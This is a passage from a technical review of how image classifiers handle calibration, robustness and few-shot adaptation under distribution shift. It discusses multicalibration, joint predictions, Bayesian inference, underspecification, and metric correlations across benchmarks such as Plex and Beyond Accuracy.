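The camera example fits this formula if Y is 1 for a correct diagnosis and p is the network's confidence. At the clinic where 90% of scans come from the old camera, r is 1.8 for the old camera and 0.2 for the new one. The average error is 0.5 × 1.8 × (0.65 − 0.80) + 0.5 × 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.80) = −0.12, the same gap as before. Correcting the confidence to 0.65 for the old camera and 0.95 for the new one would remove the gap for any mix of scans from the two cameras.

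Kim and colleagues tested multicalibration on two American health surveys that had sampled different mixes of people. They used data from one survey, where 15-year mortality was 27.7%, to estimate mortality in the other, where it was 17.6%. An ordinary random forest, which averages many decision trees, was off by 1.11 percentage points overall, and a multicalibrated version by 0.52. The usual statistical method, which reweights the source data to resemble each target, was off by 2.37. Multicalibration also reduced the forest's error in 11 of 12 demographic groups, but raised it from 0.51 to 2.19 points among people aged 75 and over.

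The choice of C matters a great deal. In a second test, on voting rates, Kim and colleagues used different types of model to generate artificial shifts. A predictor multicalibrated with decision trees did well when a decision tree generated the shift but made considerable errors when a logistic regression did. The estimates for computer-security answers have the same weakness. Fedorova and colleagues had multicalibrated them by topic, but the remaining errors depended on how the language model had reasoned, which the topic groups did not capture.

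Even when C is right, this guarantee covers only the average outcome in the target population. It does not ensure that the network ranks individual patients well or that its accuracy stays high. It also requires source data that contain every kind of input found in the target, because r is otherwise infinite. It therefore does not apply when the source contains only photographs and the target includes drawings.

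Later work relaxes some of these limits. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from averages to prediction and uncertainty estimates on unseen targets. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) also covers cases where the right answer for a given input changes. Its groups depend on both inputs and outcomes, and multicalibration over such groups is equivalent to invariance, which connects it to the result of Wald and colleagues. This extension requires a larger collection C, which must include every ratio between the target and source distributions.

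### Two coins and the ability to learn

All these results concern a fixed network. Good predictions from a fixed network imply nothing about how well it will learn, as two models of a coin show. Model E assigns probability 1 to the coin being fair. Model F starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias q, so every probability of heads between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

| Prediction | Model E | Model F |
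|---|---|---|
| Heads on the next toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads on both of the next two tosses | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads on the next toss, after 9 heads in 10 tosses | 1/2 | 10/12 |

Models E and F get the same score on any metric computed from predictions of the first toss. Model F gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/3, which is the average of q² over all values of q from 0 to 1. After h heads in n tosses, Model F gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss, while Model E never changes its prediction.

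Which model is better depends on the coin. A fair coin gives exactly nine heads in ten tosses about 1% of the time, and in those cases learning from the tosses makes Model F's predictions worse. When the coin's bias is unknown, Model E's failure to learn is a serious fault.

The difference was already visible before any toss, in the prediction for two tosses together. This is a *joint prediction*, and it determines how a model should update:

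P(second is heads | first is heads) = P(both are heads) / P(first is heads)

Model F gives (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, and Model E gives (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. In the same way, a network's joint predictions for several images imply how its prediction for the next image should change after it sees a few labels. But this relates only loosely to k-shot tests, because fine-tuning changes the weights by gradient steps and need not follow this rule.

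Joint predictions could also keep active learning from wasting labels on ambiguous pictures, a problem that margin sampling can have. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) points out that joint predictions can show whether training on an input would resolve the uncertainty, while a prediction for that input alone cannot.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows how serious this problem can be. In one example, a player chooses among K actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. For all but one action, the reward is random, with an equal chance of 1 or 0 on each try. The remaining action always gives the same reward, but the player does not know which. The best plan is to try that action first, then keep choosing it if the reward is 1 and switch to another if it is 0. Predictions for single tries give every action a 0.5 chance of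 a reward of 1, so a player who relies on them needs on the order of K tries to find the informative action.

Even a decision made only once can need joint predictions. For example, a service recommends two films to a viewer who belongs to one of two equally likely types. Film 1 almost certainly pleases the first type and almost never pleases the second, while film 2 does the reverse. Each has an average chance of 0.5 of being liked, compared with 0.62 for films 3 and 4. Films 3 and 4 therefore look better when each film is predicted individually, but there is a chance of more than 10% that the viewer likes neither. Almost every viewer will like one of films 1 and 2.

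Wen and colleagues also prove two positive results. The first is about a model that learns from a stream of data and keeps only its current parameters. If its single predictions stay close to the best possible throughout the stream, its parameters must retain nearly all the information in past data about future outcomes taken together. Good single predictions therefore imply the ability to learn when the model makes them at every stage of learning, rather than at just one moment. Second, accurate joint predictions are enough for good decisions. If a model's joint predictions differ from the ideal ones by an expected KL divergence d, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, choosing the action with the best predicted reward loses at most √(2d) in reward on average.

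In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) looked for the same gap in trained networks. They used small neural networks to generate random two-class problems, trained several methods on these problems, and measured the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the predictions, for one input at a time and for ten together.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Error, one input | Error, ten inputs |
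|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling from the posterior over weights | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The first three methods score almost identically on every ordinary measure, but the one with prior functions makes much better joint predictions. A prior function is a fixed random network added to each member of the ensemble, which makes the members disagree more where data are scarce. Osband and colleagues then had several methods choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. The error in joint predictions on ten inputs correlated strongly with the reward a method missed, while the error on one input had no significant correlation.

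These problems were artificial, with two-dimensional inputs for the prediction test, so the gap may be a different size on real images. Wen and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Wang, Sun and Grosse concluded that, in practice, joint log-likelihood adds little to scores for single predictions. However, *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that adding a small network, called an epinet, to an ImageNet classifier improved its joint predictions while leaving its single predictions almost unchanged. It remains unclear how often the difference matters outside such tests.

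### The Bayesian argument for a single model

Model F is a small example of Bayesian inference, which offers the strongest theoretical reason to expect one model to meet all three requirements. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its weights θ. The training data D turn this into a posterior distribution, p(θ|D), which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. To make a prediction for a new input x*, the network averages over all possible weights:

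p(y*|x*, D) = ∫ p(y*|x*, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

In principle, this *posterior predictive distribution* serves all three aims. It expresses uncertainty because plausible networks that disagree produce a spread-out average. It helps under distribution shift because networks that agree on the training data may disagree on unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the confidence there. And it adapts because new examples D′ update the posterior by the same rule as before:

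p(θ|D, D′) ∝ p(D′|θ) p(θ|D)

If the prior and the model correctly describe how the data arise, no method that uses the same data can achieve a better expected log-likelihood than Bayesian inference. Real networks violate these conditions in several ways.

The model class may be wrong. Suppose a model allows only two biases for a coin, 0.3 and 0.9, and the coin is fair. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the data favour 0.3 over 0.9 by a factor of (0.21/0.09)⁵⁰, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁸. The posterior then puts almost all its probability on a wrong answer, and more tosses concentrate it further. Model E is an extreme case because its prior allows only a fair coin. A classifier with a fixed list of dog breeds has a similar problem when shown a coyote.

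Computing the integral exactly is also infeasible, because a network may have hundreds of millions of weights. Developers have to approximate it, and a poor approximation can lose the benefits. In Osband and colleagues' tests, sampling from the posterior worked best but took orders of magnitude more computation than the alternatives, so they left it out of the repeated-choice experiment. Bayes by Backprop, which needs less computation because it fits a simple distribution to the weights, had an error of 1.375 on ten inputs, no better than the single network's.

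A prior over a network's weights may poorly express what anyone believes about the function the network computes. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, discuss a classifier with two input features, one of which hardly varies in training. Suppose this feature is brightness, coded as 0 in every training image, and a new image has a brightness of 4. The other feature gives "dog" a score of 4 against "cat", or a confidence of 98%. The training data contain no information about the weight for brightness, so its posterior is the same as its prior. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, the confidence averaged over the posterior stays at about 98%. If the standard deviation is 10, it falls to about 54%. Any drop in confidence on the unfamiliar image therefore comes entirely from the prior's standard deviation, which the developer chose,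 often for convenience.

Slavutsky and Blei propose a prior that depends on the new input as well as the training inputs, so an unusual input can widen the range of plausible weights. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates under shift on artificial and real data. However, they train the method on shifts simulated by drawing small samples from the training set, so it still depends on how well those samples represent later shifts.

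### When many networks fit the same data

Brightness is an example of *underspecification*, in which many different networks do equally well in training and testing. Suppose that in every scan from the training source, a feature x₁ for visible disease has the same value as a feature x₂ for a technician's mark. Networks that use x₁, x₂ or their average give identical outputs on these scans, so their accuracy, calibration and selective prediction are also identical. At a hospital where technicians make no marks, the network that uses only x₂ misses every case of the disease.

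Alexander D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, first released in 2020. The tumour networks that Miller and colleagues tested on Camelyon17 are a practical example. One response is to add more tests, including tests on shifted data.

Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that even this can miss important differences when people use a model as a measuring instrument. She trained two linear models to infer temperature from partly overlapping sets of air-quality sensors, then tested them on a later period, after a gap in which the sensors' behaviour could drift. The models had similar average errors in both periods and broadly comparable calibration, and added noise harmed them to a similar degree. Yet the difference between their readings varied systematically with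 the true temperature. A weather station that replaced one model with the other could therefore record a false change in climate.

The experiment is small, and Žliobaitė chose the sensor sets for demonstration. Its result is also less damaging to ordinary testing than it first appears. If two models disagree on average at a given true temperature, at least one must be wrong on average there, and breaking down the errors by temperature would reveal this. But that requires reliable reference values, which scientists often lack for the quantities they most want to infer. Žliobaitė recommends that developers train several versions of a model and compare their readings, which they can do even without reference values.

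## Which scores rise together across many models?

In practice, neural networks might tend to be good or bad at calibration, robustness and quick learning together, even though the definitions of these properties don't require it. If so, a developer could test one property and make a fair guess about the others. Researchers check this by scoring many networks on two measures and computing the correlation between the scores. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when there is no linear trend. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on how similarly the two measures order the networks.

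### Predicting reliability from pretraining

Tran and colleagues found that a network's loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise, correlated closely with most of its later task scores when measured on pretraining images held back from training. It did not correlate closely with the two calibration measures, ECE and the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers. The correlation with few-shot accuracy was stronger with 25 examples per class than with one.

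The AUROC for open-set recognition had the strongest link to the pretraining loss, with a Pearson correlation of 0.99. This is surprising because open-set recognition belongs to the uncertainty family, yet it followed the pretraining loss more closely than selective prediction did. Tran and colleagues suggest that good predictions may matter more for this task than good uncertainty estimates. One possible reason is that a better classifier is more confident on images of classes it knows, which makes unknown images easier to tell apart even if their own scores stay the same.

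They also correlated the loss on the training images with the average score in each family. A negative correlation means that networks with a lower loss scored higher.

| Training loss on | Robust generalisation | Uncertainty | Adaptation | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFT (pretraining) | −0.973 | −0.762 | −0.982 | −0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 (fine-tuning) | −0.909 | 0.173 | −0.376 | −0.494 |
| CIFAR-100 (fine-tuning) | −0.965 | −0.271 | −0.360 | −0.517 |
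| ImageNet (fine-tuning) | −0.957 | 0.038 | 0.440 | −0.566 |

Pretraining loss predicts all three families of scores (uncertainty, robust generalisation and few-shot adaptation), while fine-tuning loss predicts only robust generalisation. That second link is unsurprising, because the robustness score includes accuracy and log-likelihood on ordinary test images from the fine-tuning datasets. Few-shot tests start again from the pretrained network, so fitting ImageNet well in fine-tuning cannot help them directly. A lower fine-tuning loss need not improve uncertainty scores either, because a network, like the few-shot probe, can lower its training loss just by becoming more confident, without becoming better calibrated.

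The positive sign on 0.440 may be a misprint. The adaptation figures for both CIFAR datasets are negative. So is the correlation between ImageNet loss and the overall score (−0.566), and adaptation seems to make up most of that score. With either sign, the correlation is much weaker than the one with pretraining loss.

All of these correlations come from a small group of similar networks. Tran and colleagues do not say how many they used, but their longest list of image networks has 14, all Vision Transformers and 12 of them pretrained on JFT. Several of those 12 share one pretrained network and differ only in fine-tuning. Even if all 14 were independent, a correlation of 0.762 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.39 to 0.92, and the ImageNet correlations of 0.038 and 0.440 would both be compatible with no relationship. The list also mixes small, medium and large networks. The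 small ones do worse on most tasks, so a few of them could account for much of any high correlation.

Pretraining loss is also comparable only between networks pretrained on the same data. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has no training loss on JFT, so JFT loss cannot explain why networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did better in the few-shot tests. A low loss does not ensure good scores on unusual data either. The largest Plex network tended to score lower on datasets unlike JFT, such as aerial images and slides of colorectal tissue, and the size of the fine-tuning dataset made no clear difference.

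On the retina scans, the networks' ranking by selective prediction differed between countries, as did their ranking by accuracy. Tran and colleagues scored six networks by averaging each network's AUROC for finding disease as it withheld more and more scans. The ensemble trained from scratch came first on American scans, with 95.0%, and last on Indian scans, with 77.9%. Plex L pretrained on JFT came fifth on the American scans, with 92.7%, and first on the Indian ones, with 84.8%. The rank correlation between the two countries works out to about −0.67, but six networks are too few to establish a general rule.

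### A comparison of 326 image classifiers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger and more varied sample. It tests 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks, Transformers and vision-language models, on nine measures.

| Measure | How they computed it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of ordinary ImageNet test images classified correctly |
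| Adversarial robustness | Share of that accuracy left after small changes to the pixels that aim to cause errors |
| Corruption robustness | Share of that accuracy left on ImageNet-C |
| Out-of-domain robustness | Share of that accuracy left on artistic renditions, sketches, stylised images, edge drawings and silhouettes |
| Calibration error | ECE combined with a classwise calibration error |
| Class balance | How little accuracy and confidence vary between classes |
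| Object focus | How little accuracy depends on a background that suits the object |
| Shape bias | How often the network goes by shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a cat with an elephant's skin |
| Parameters | Number of weights |

Most of the desirable qualities rose together. More accurate networks tended to have better out-of-domain and adversarial robustness, better object focus, a stronger shape bias and more even results across classes. Object focus correlated strongly with every other quality measured except calibration error. Hesse and colleagues conclude that there are few trade-offs between the qualities they measured, so building a network that does well on many of them is realistic.

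Some of this agreement follows from how the measures are defined. The robustness scores are shares of clean accuracy, and such ratios can rise with accuracy even among ordinary models. Class balance can also rise with accuracy, because no class can exceed 100% and a network with 90% accuracy overall therefore has less room for variation between classes than one with 75%.

The different kinds of robustness did not all rise together either. Across the 326 networks, adversarial robustness had no significant correlation with corruption robustness (p = 0.84) or with out-of-domain robustness (p = 0.15). Here p is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the two measures were unrelated.

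Calibration is the clearest exception to the general pattern, as it was for the Plex networks. Hesse and colleagues write that calibration error correlates significantly only with out-of-domain robustness, class balance and shape bias. They contradict this in an appendix, where they describe a negative correlation between accuracy and calibration error as significant at p < 0.05. Whether that correlation is significant makes little practical difference, because with 326 networks a rank correlation of only about 0.11 would reach the threshold, and one ranking would then account for about 1% of the variation in the other.

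The comparison also leaves out few-shot adaptation and the detection of unknown classes, both of which the Plex definition requires. Hesse and colleagues chose only tests that need no fine-tuning, which excludes few-shot and active learning. They estimate that retraining all their networks on one more dataset would take 3,260 hours of computing, even at ten hours per network. They excluded the detection of unknown classes because the result depends on the detection method paired with each network. The claim that adaptation rises with the other requirements therefore rests mainly on the small Plex sample.

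### The mixed results of vision-language models

Vision-language models show how far apart two of these measures can be. Hesse and colleagues compared 24 of them with standard networks of corresponding designs. The vision-language models had no training on ImageNet's labels. These are the average scores:

| Measure | Standard networks | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.74 |
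| Out-of-domain robustness | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0044 | 0.0337 |
| Class balance | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Shape bias | 0.35 | 0.56 |

The vision-language models were on average as accurate on sketches, silhouettes and similar images as on ordinary photographs (an out-of-domain score of 1.00), while the standard networks kept only 56% of their accuracy. But the vision-language models had no advantage on blurred or noisy photographs, and their calibration error was nearly eight times that of the standard networks.

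The vision-language models' out-of-domain scores partly reflect the drawings in their training data. Hesse and colleagues argue that the drawings are not the whole explanation, because these models outperform other networks trained on similarly large datasets. Vision-language models take 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on out-of-domain images, and the best scores 0.87, against 0.79 for the best network trained without text. But that network, a version of DINOv2, was trained on 142 million images, while several of the vision-language models were trained on between 400 million and 2 billion. The contents of the datasets also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language.

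The calibration error of 0.0337 looks small only because Hesse and colleagues take the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of ECE and a classwise error that is tiny for almost any network. For each class, they compute the classwise error by sorting all test images by the probability the network gave that class, splitting them into 15 groups of equal size, and averaging the gap between this probability and the share of images that belong to the class. With 1,000 classes, both the probability and the share are close to zero in most groups.

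A made-up classifier shows what the combined figure can mean. Suppose it is right 74% of the time but gives every class a probability of about 0.001, with just enough variation to put the right class first. Its ECE is about 0.74. For each class, all 50 of its images fall into the top group of about 3,333, where they make up 1.5%. The gap there is about 0.014, and it is 0.001 in the other 14 groups, for an average of about 0.0019. The combined error is then

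√(0.74 × 0.0019) ≈ 0.037

The average for the vision-language models is close to this, so they may have been severely underconfident because they lacked a suitable temperature. If so, much of the error would be easy to correct.

Nearly uniform probabilities would also explain the high class balance. Half of that score depends on how much average confidence varies between classes, and a classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.001 scores perfectly on that half. Hesse and colleagues instead suggest that training without class labels produces features less tailored to particular classes. Their results fit either explanation, and reporting the two halves of the score separately would help decide which explanation is better.

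### Accuracy and unknown classes

Galil and colleagues studied open-set recognition, which the 326-model comparison did not cover. In their benchmark of 525 ImageNet classifiers, accuracy was the best single predictor of how well a network detected unknown classes, with a Spearman correlation of 0.65. This is well below the 0.99 for the Plex networks. The two correlations use different predictors, but other factors can also affect the results more in a sample with many network designs and training methods.

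Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on how difficult the unknown classes were. It would be easy to conclude that accuracy stops helping once a network is good enough. But a correlation also shrinks when a sample covers a narrower range, even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Let u be the spread of accuracy in the selected group divided by its spread in the full sample. For a linear relationship with constant scatter, the correlation in the selected group is

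r_selected = r u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If accuracy were normally distributed, u would be about 0.47 for the top fifth. A correlation of 0.65 would then fall to about 0.37, which is within the range Galil and colleagues found. The weaker correlation is therefore roughly what we would expect if accuracy mattered as much among the top fifth as among all the models.

This explanation does not help a developer choosing among highly accurate networks, for whom the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers is more useful. Its correlation with open-set detection was between 0.4 and 0.5 across all the networks but between 0.54 and 0.77 among the most accurate fifth. Both measures depend on how a network ranks inputs by confidence, which may matter more when accuracies are similar.

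The ranking of networks was also fairly stable across levels of difficulty, so testing a few levels usually identifies the best ones. Galil and colleagues caution that this holds only if the detection score stays the same. Replacing softmax confidence with another score greatly improved some networks and made others worse.

### Do more accurate networks have worse calibration?

Studies disagree on whether calibration improves with accuracy, though their findings can both be correct for the networks they sampled. According to Hesse and colleagues, Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that calibration error rose with accuracy among the networks of the time, while Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that it fell with accuracy among recent Transformers.

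Suppose a researcher tests three older networks and three newer ones:

| Family | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 70%, 75%, 80% | 4%, 6%, 8% |
| Newer | 80%, 85%, 90% | 1%, 2%, 3% |

Within each family, ECE rises with accuracy and the correlation is exactly 1. Across all six networks it is −0.33, because the newer family is both more accurate and better calibrated on average. The covariance, which gives a correlation its sign, splits into two parts:

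total covariance = average covariance within families + covariance between family averages

Here the first part is 5 and the second is −10, so the total is −5. The total depends on how many networks of each kind the researcher includes. If the older networks outnumbered the newer ones by nine to one, the second part would shrink to −3.6 and the overall correlation would be +0.27, without any change to the networks themselves.

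The 326 classifiers show a similar but much weaker pattern. Calibration error rose with accuracy for convolutional networks and fell with it for Transformers, but neither correlation was significant. Hesse and colleagues also tried and failed to reproduce the 2017 result with comparable networks, but they used only two. DenseNet161 was slightly less accurate than ResNet152 (77.1% against 78.3%) and had a slightly higher ECE (0.06 against 0.05). Any two networks that differ on both scores give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, so this is very weak evidence against the older finding.

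The choice of measure can also change the answer. Hesse and colleagues report that longer training improves calibration, which contradicts Minderer and colleagues. In their main comparison, networks trained for 600 passes through the data with a modern recipe had an average combined error of 0.0030, against 0.0044 for standard training. But on five ResNets similar to those in the earlier study, the modern recipe gave a higher plain ECE, 0.0845 against 0.0396. The two comparisons cover different networks, so the measure may be only part of the reason. Training length cannot be the full explanation either, because a related recipe with 300 passes had an even higher ECE of 0.1025.

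The correlation between accuracy and ECE can also depend on whether ECE is measured before or after temperature scaling, which reversed the ECE order of ConvNeXt and an older Vision Transformer. The dataset matters too. Tao, Zhu and colleagues found little correlation between ECE rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so accuracy is unlikely to predict calibration reliably across datasets.

The relationships between other pairs of measures also depend on which models are sampled. Convolutional networks with better adversarial robustness tended to have worse corruption and out-of-domain robustness, while the opposite was true of Transformers. The negative link appeared only among convolutional networks trained on standard ImageNet, not among those trained on the larger ImageNet-21K. Networks trained with the modern recipes may have contributed to it, because with the 600-pass version, average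 adversarial robustness rose from 0.12 to 0.47 while corruption robustness fell from 0.50 to 0.06.

### What an average can hide

When most scores rise together, researchers may combine them into one number. Tran and colleagues do this by putting every metric on a scale from 0 to 100 and taking the unweighted average of all 139 image metrics. For ECE, they use 100 minus the error in percentage points.

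Calibration has little influence on this average. The image networks had an average ECE below 2.5% on ordinary test data, so each scored about 97.5 or more on that metric. Halving an ECE of 2.5% would add 1.25 points to one of 139 metrics, which would raise the average by less than 0.01 points. The uncertainty score also combines calibration with open-set recognition, which correlates almost perfectly with pretraining loss. This helps explain why the uncertainty score correlates with pretraining loss at −0.762 even though the calibration metrics are exceptions.

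The weighting can also determine which network ranks higher. Tran and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a *mixture of experts*, which sends each part of an image through only a few of its many specialised components.

| Network | Robust generalisation | Uncertainty | Adaptation | Overall score | Equal weight for each family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.13 | 92.71 | 84.65 | 85.99 | 89.50 |
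| Mixture of experts | 90.52 | 91.97 | 85.75 | 86.76 | 89.41 |

The mixture of experts scores lower than the ordinary network in two of the three families but higher overall. The published scores for these two networks and for ensembles of each are consistent with an average that gives adaptation about 80% of the weight, presumably because it has the most metrics. When each family has equal weight, as in the last column, the ordinary network scores slightly higher, and the same reversal occurs for the ensembles. The differences are small, but the overall score alone does not show that the higher-scoring network is worse in two of the three families.

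Hesse and colleagues avoid the problem of different scales with their QUBA score, short for "Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy". For each measure i, they take a network's score s_i, subtract the average μ_i of their model collection, and divide by its standard deviation σ_i. They then form a weighted average:

QUBA = Σ_i w_i (s_i − μ_i)/σ_i / Σ_i w_i

They reverse the sign for calibration error and parameter count, where lower is better, and leave out the top and bottom 10% of networks when computing μ_i and σ_i. The three robustness measures each have a weight of 1/3, object focus and shape bias each have 1/2, and the other four measures each have 1. The weights add up to 6, so calibration counts for a sixth of the total.

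This gives calibration a real influence, but strengths elsewhere can still cancel out a weakness. A network that is two standard deviations worse than average in calibration and one better in everything else scores (5 − 2)/6 = 0.5. So does a network that is half a standard deviation better in everything. The ranking contains real cases of this kind:

| Network | QUBA rank | Accuracy | Calibration error | Class balance | Parameters (millions) |
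|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B/14 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.0039 | 0.83 | 87 |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 2 | 0.85 | 0.0130 | 0.93 | 69 |
| DINOv2-B-reg | 25 | 0.85 | 0.0011 | 0.80 | 90 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 243 | 0.76 | 0.0110 | 0.89 | 427 |

Hesse and colleagues single out CLIP-L/14 for its poor calibration, but Hiera-B-Plus, which ranks second, has a higher calibration error. Hiera-B-Plus offsets this with higher accuracy, far fewer parameters and an excellent class balance. If low confidence causes both its calibration error and its class balance, then low confidence lowers the score through one term and raises it through another.

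The ranking depends little on which networks are used to compute the averages and standard deviations. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed these from random samples of 100 networks, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.97. The ranking is much less stable when a measure changes. When they replaced their test of adversarial robustness with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, almost every ordinary network failed, so the average fell to 0.04 and the standard deviation to 0.03. A ConvNeXt-B trained to resist attacks scored 0.73, about 23 standard deviations above the average. Adversarial robustness has only 1/18 of the total weight, but this result alone added about 1.3 to the network's QUBA score, more than the original winner's total of 1.08. The new top five were all networks trained to resist attacks, with accuracies between 73% and 77%.

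Hesse and colleagues point out that users can change the weights to suit their needs. Even if a user doubled the weight of calibration, high scores on other measures could still offset bad calibration. A clinic that depends on accurate probabilities could instead set a maximum calibration error, measured on its own scans, and rank only the networks below it.

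## Why does confidence go wrong when the data shift?

Suppose a network classifies 90% of its ordinary test images correctly, with an average confidence of 92%. On images from a new source, its accuracy falls to 60% and its average confidence to 80%. The confidence did react, but too little, and the gap grew from 2 points to 20:

new gap = old gap + fall in accuracy − fall in confidence = 2 + 30 − 12 = 20

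The ECE is at least as large as this gap. A user who relies on the average confidence of 80% expects 20 errors in every 100 images but gets 40.

### What softmax confidence leaves out

In training, a network learns how strongly each feature of an image points to each class. If the same features appear in images from a new source, they produce the same scores and confidence, even if they predict the class less reliably there. Blur or noise usually weakens the features, which brings the class scores closer together and lowers the confidence. In a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar kind of animal, the features may be as strong as ever, so the confidence may stay high.

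Confidence need not fall far from the training data either, because the softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. Suppose a network's score for "dog" exceeds its score for "cat" by 2x, where x is a feature that averages 2 for dogs and −2 for cats. A typical dog has a gap of 4 and a confidence of 98%. An input with x = 10, unlike any dog in the training data, has a gap of 20 and a confidence above 99.9999%. An input with x = 2 still gets 98% if it is strange in some way the network ignores. Confidence falls only when an input moves towards the boundary between the classes. Deep networks are not linear like this one, but many are linear within separate regions of the input space, so their confidence can also grow far from the data.

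### The first large test

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. For images, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them under 16 types of distortion, each at five intensities. They compared plain softmax confidence, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, and dropout, which averages predictions over several passes with random units switched off. They also tested variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the weights, and versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer.

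Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under mild distortion but a considerably higher one under strong distortion, so good calibration on the original data did not guarantee good calibration on the new data. It still did much better than unadjusted confidence, but ensembles and dropout tended to do better than both. Ensembles had the highest accuracy under shift and the lowest ECE under the stronger distortions. Size alone did not explain this, because doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve results under medium or strong distortion. An ensemble of five networks was enough to get most of the benefit.

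In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, Ovadia and colleagues found that results on ordinary test data can be misleading. Variational inference had the worst accuracy on unaltered digits, but by far the best Brier score once they had rotated or moved the digits far enough. Most methods still made highly confident predictions on images that were not digits.

Some image networks developed since 2019 are underconfident on ordinary data, as Hekler and colleagues found, which offsets part of the overconfidence caused by a shift. If the network in the opening example had started with a confidence of 80%, the same falls in confidence and accuracy would have left it at 68% confidence and 60% accuracy, a gap of 8 points. Large pretrained networks also seem to cope better with shifts. On the Indian retina scans, the negative log-likelihood of the pretrained Plex L was about half that of the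 ensemble trained from scratch. But most of these studies tested distortions or changes of style, which alter how an image looks.

### New subtypes of known classes

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) tests a change that leaves the images looking normal. A network learns broad categories such as "bird" from some species, then has to recognise other species as birds. This differs from rejecting an unknown class because the right answer is still one of the categories the network learned.

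Su and colleagues' largest dataset, ImageNet-25, has 25 broad categories. The training data cover 383 subtypes and the test data another 3,872. They trained five architectures on it from random weights: AlexNet and two ResNets, which are convolutional networks of increasing depth; ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer; and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional design.

| Network | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Confidence, seen → unseen | ECE, seen → unseen | Rise in ECE (points) |
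|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 80.7% → 51.3% | 82.8% → 72.7% | 2.1% → 21.4% | 19.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.0% → 60.0% | 92.6% → 81.2% | 2.6% → 21.2% | 18.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5% → 21.7% | 19.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.1% → 50.1% | 92.5% → 83.9% | 8.4% → 33.8% | 25.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 91.3% → 61.3% | 95.4% → 86.7% | 4.1% → 25.4% | 21.3 |

The ResNets come close to the invented figures above. The newer designs did no better, and the Vision Transformer did worst. The rise was 20 to 28 points on three other datasets, but only 5 to 9 points on iNaturalist. There, the networks learned to recognize 25 orders of living things from 3,427 species and lost only 7 to 13 points of accuracy on new species. These results come from single training runs, though a second run gave similar gaps.

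To check whether any loss of accuracy would have the same effect, Su and colleagues corrupted images of seen subtypes until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on unseen ones. On ImageNet-25, its confidence fell by an average of 18.6 points on the corrupted images, compared with 10.8 on the unseen subtypes. The network was overconfident in both cases, but much more so on the unseen subtypes, whose images were uncorrupted.

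Variety in the training data greatly affected how well the network handled new subtypes. It had seen 117 kinds of dog, and its ECE on new kinds was 2.2%. It had seen only three kinds of big cat, and on new ones its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3% and its ECE reached 80.6%. The network may have classified many of these images as "cat", which was a separate category. In a controlled test with a fixed number of images per category, training on four subtypes instead of one reduced the rise in ECE from 30.6 to 22.6 points. Developers with a limited budget for images should therefore spread it over many subtypes.

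Pretraining also helped, but only partly. When Su and colleagues used a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, ECE rose by 12.8 points instead of 19.2. Accuracy fell almost as much as without pretraining (28.0 points instead of 30.3), but confidence fell more (14.5 points instead of 11.2). This pretraining had taught the network to tell 1,000 specific classes apart, including all the seen subtypes, so its features preserved differences that a network trained only on broad categories can discard. Under corruption, however, the pretrained network's confidence fell by only 0.56 points for each point of accuracy lost, compared with 0.76 without pretraining. The experiment does not show what pretraining on billions of images would do.

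### Why temperature scaling cannot restore the ranking

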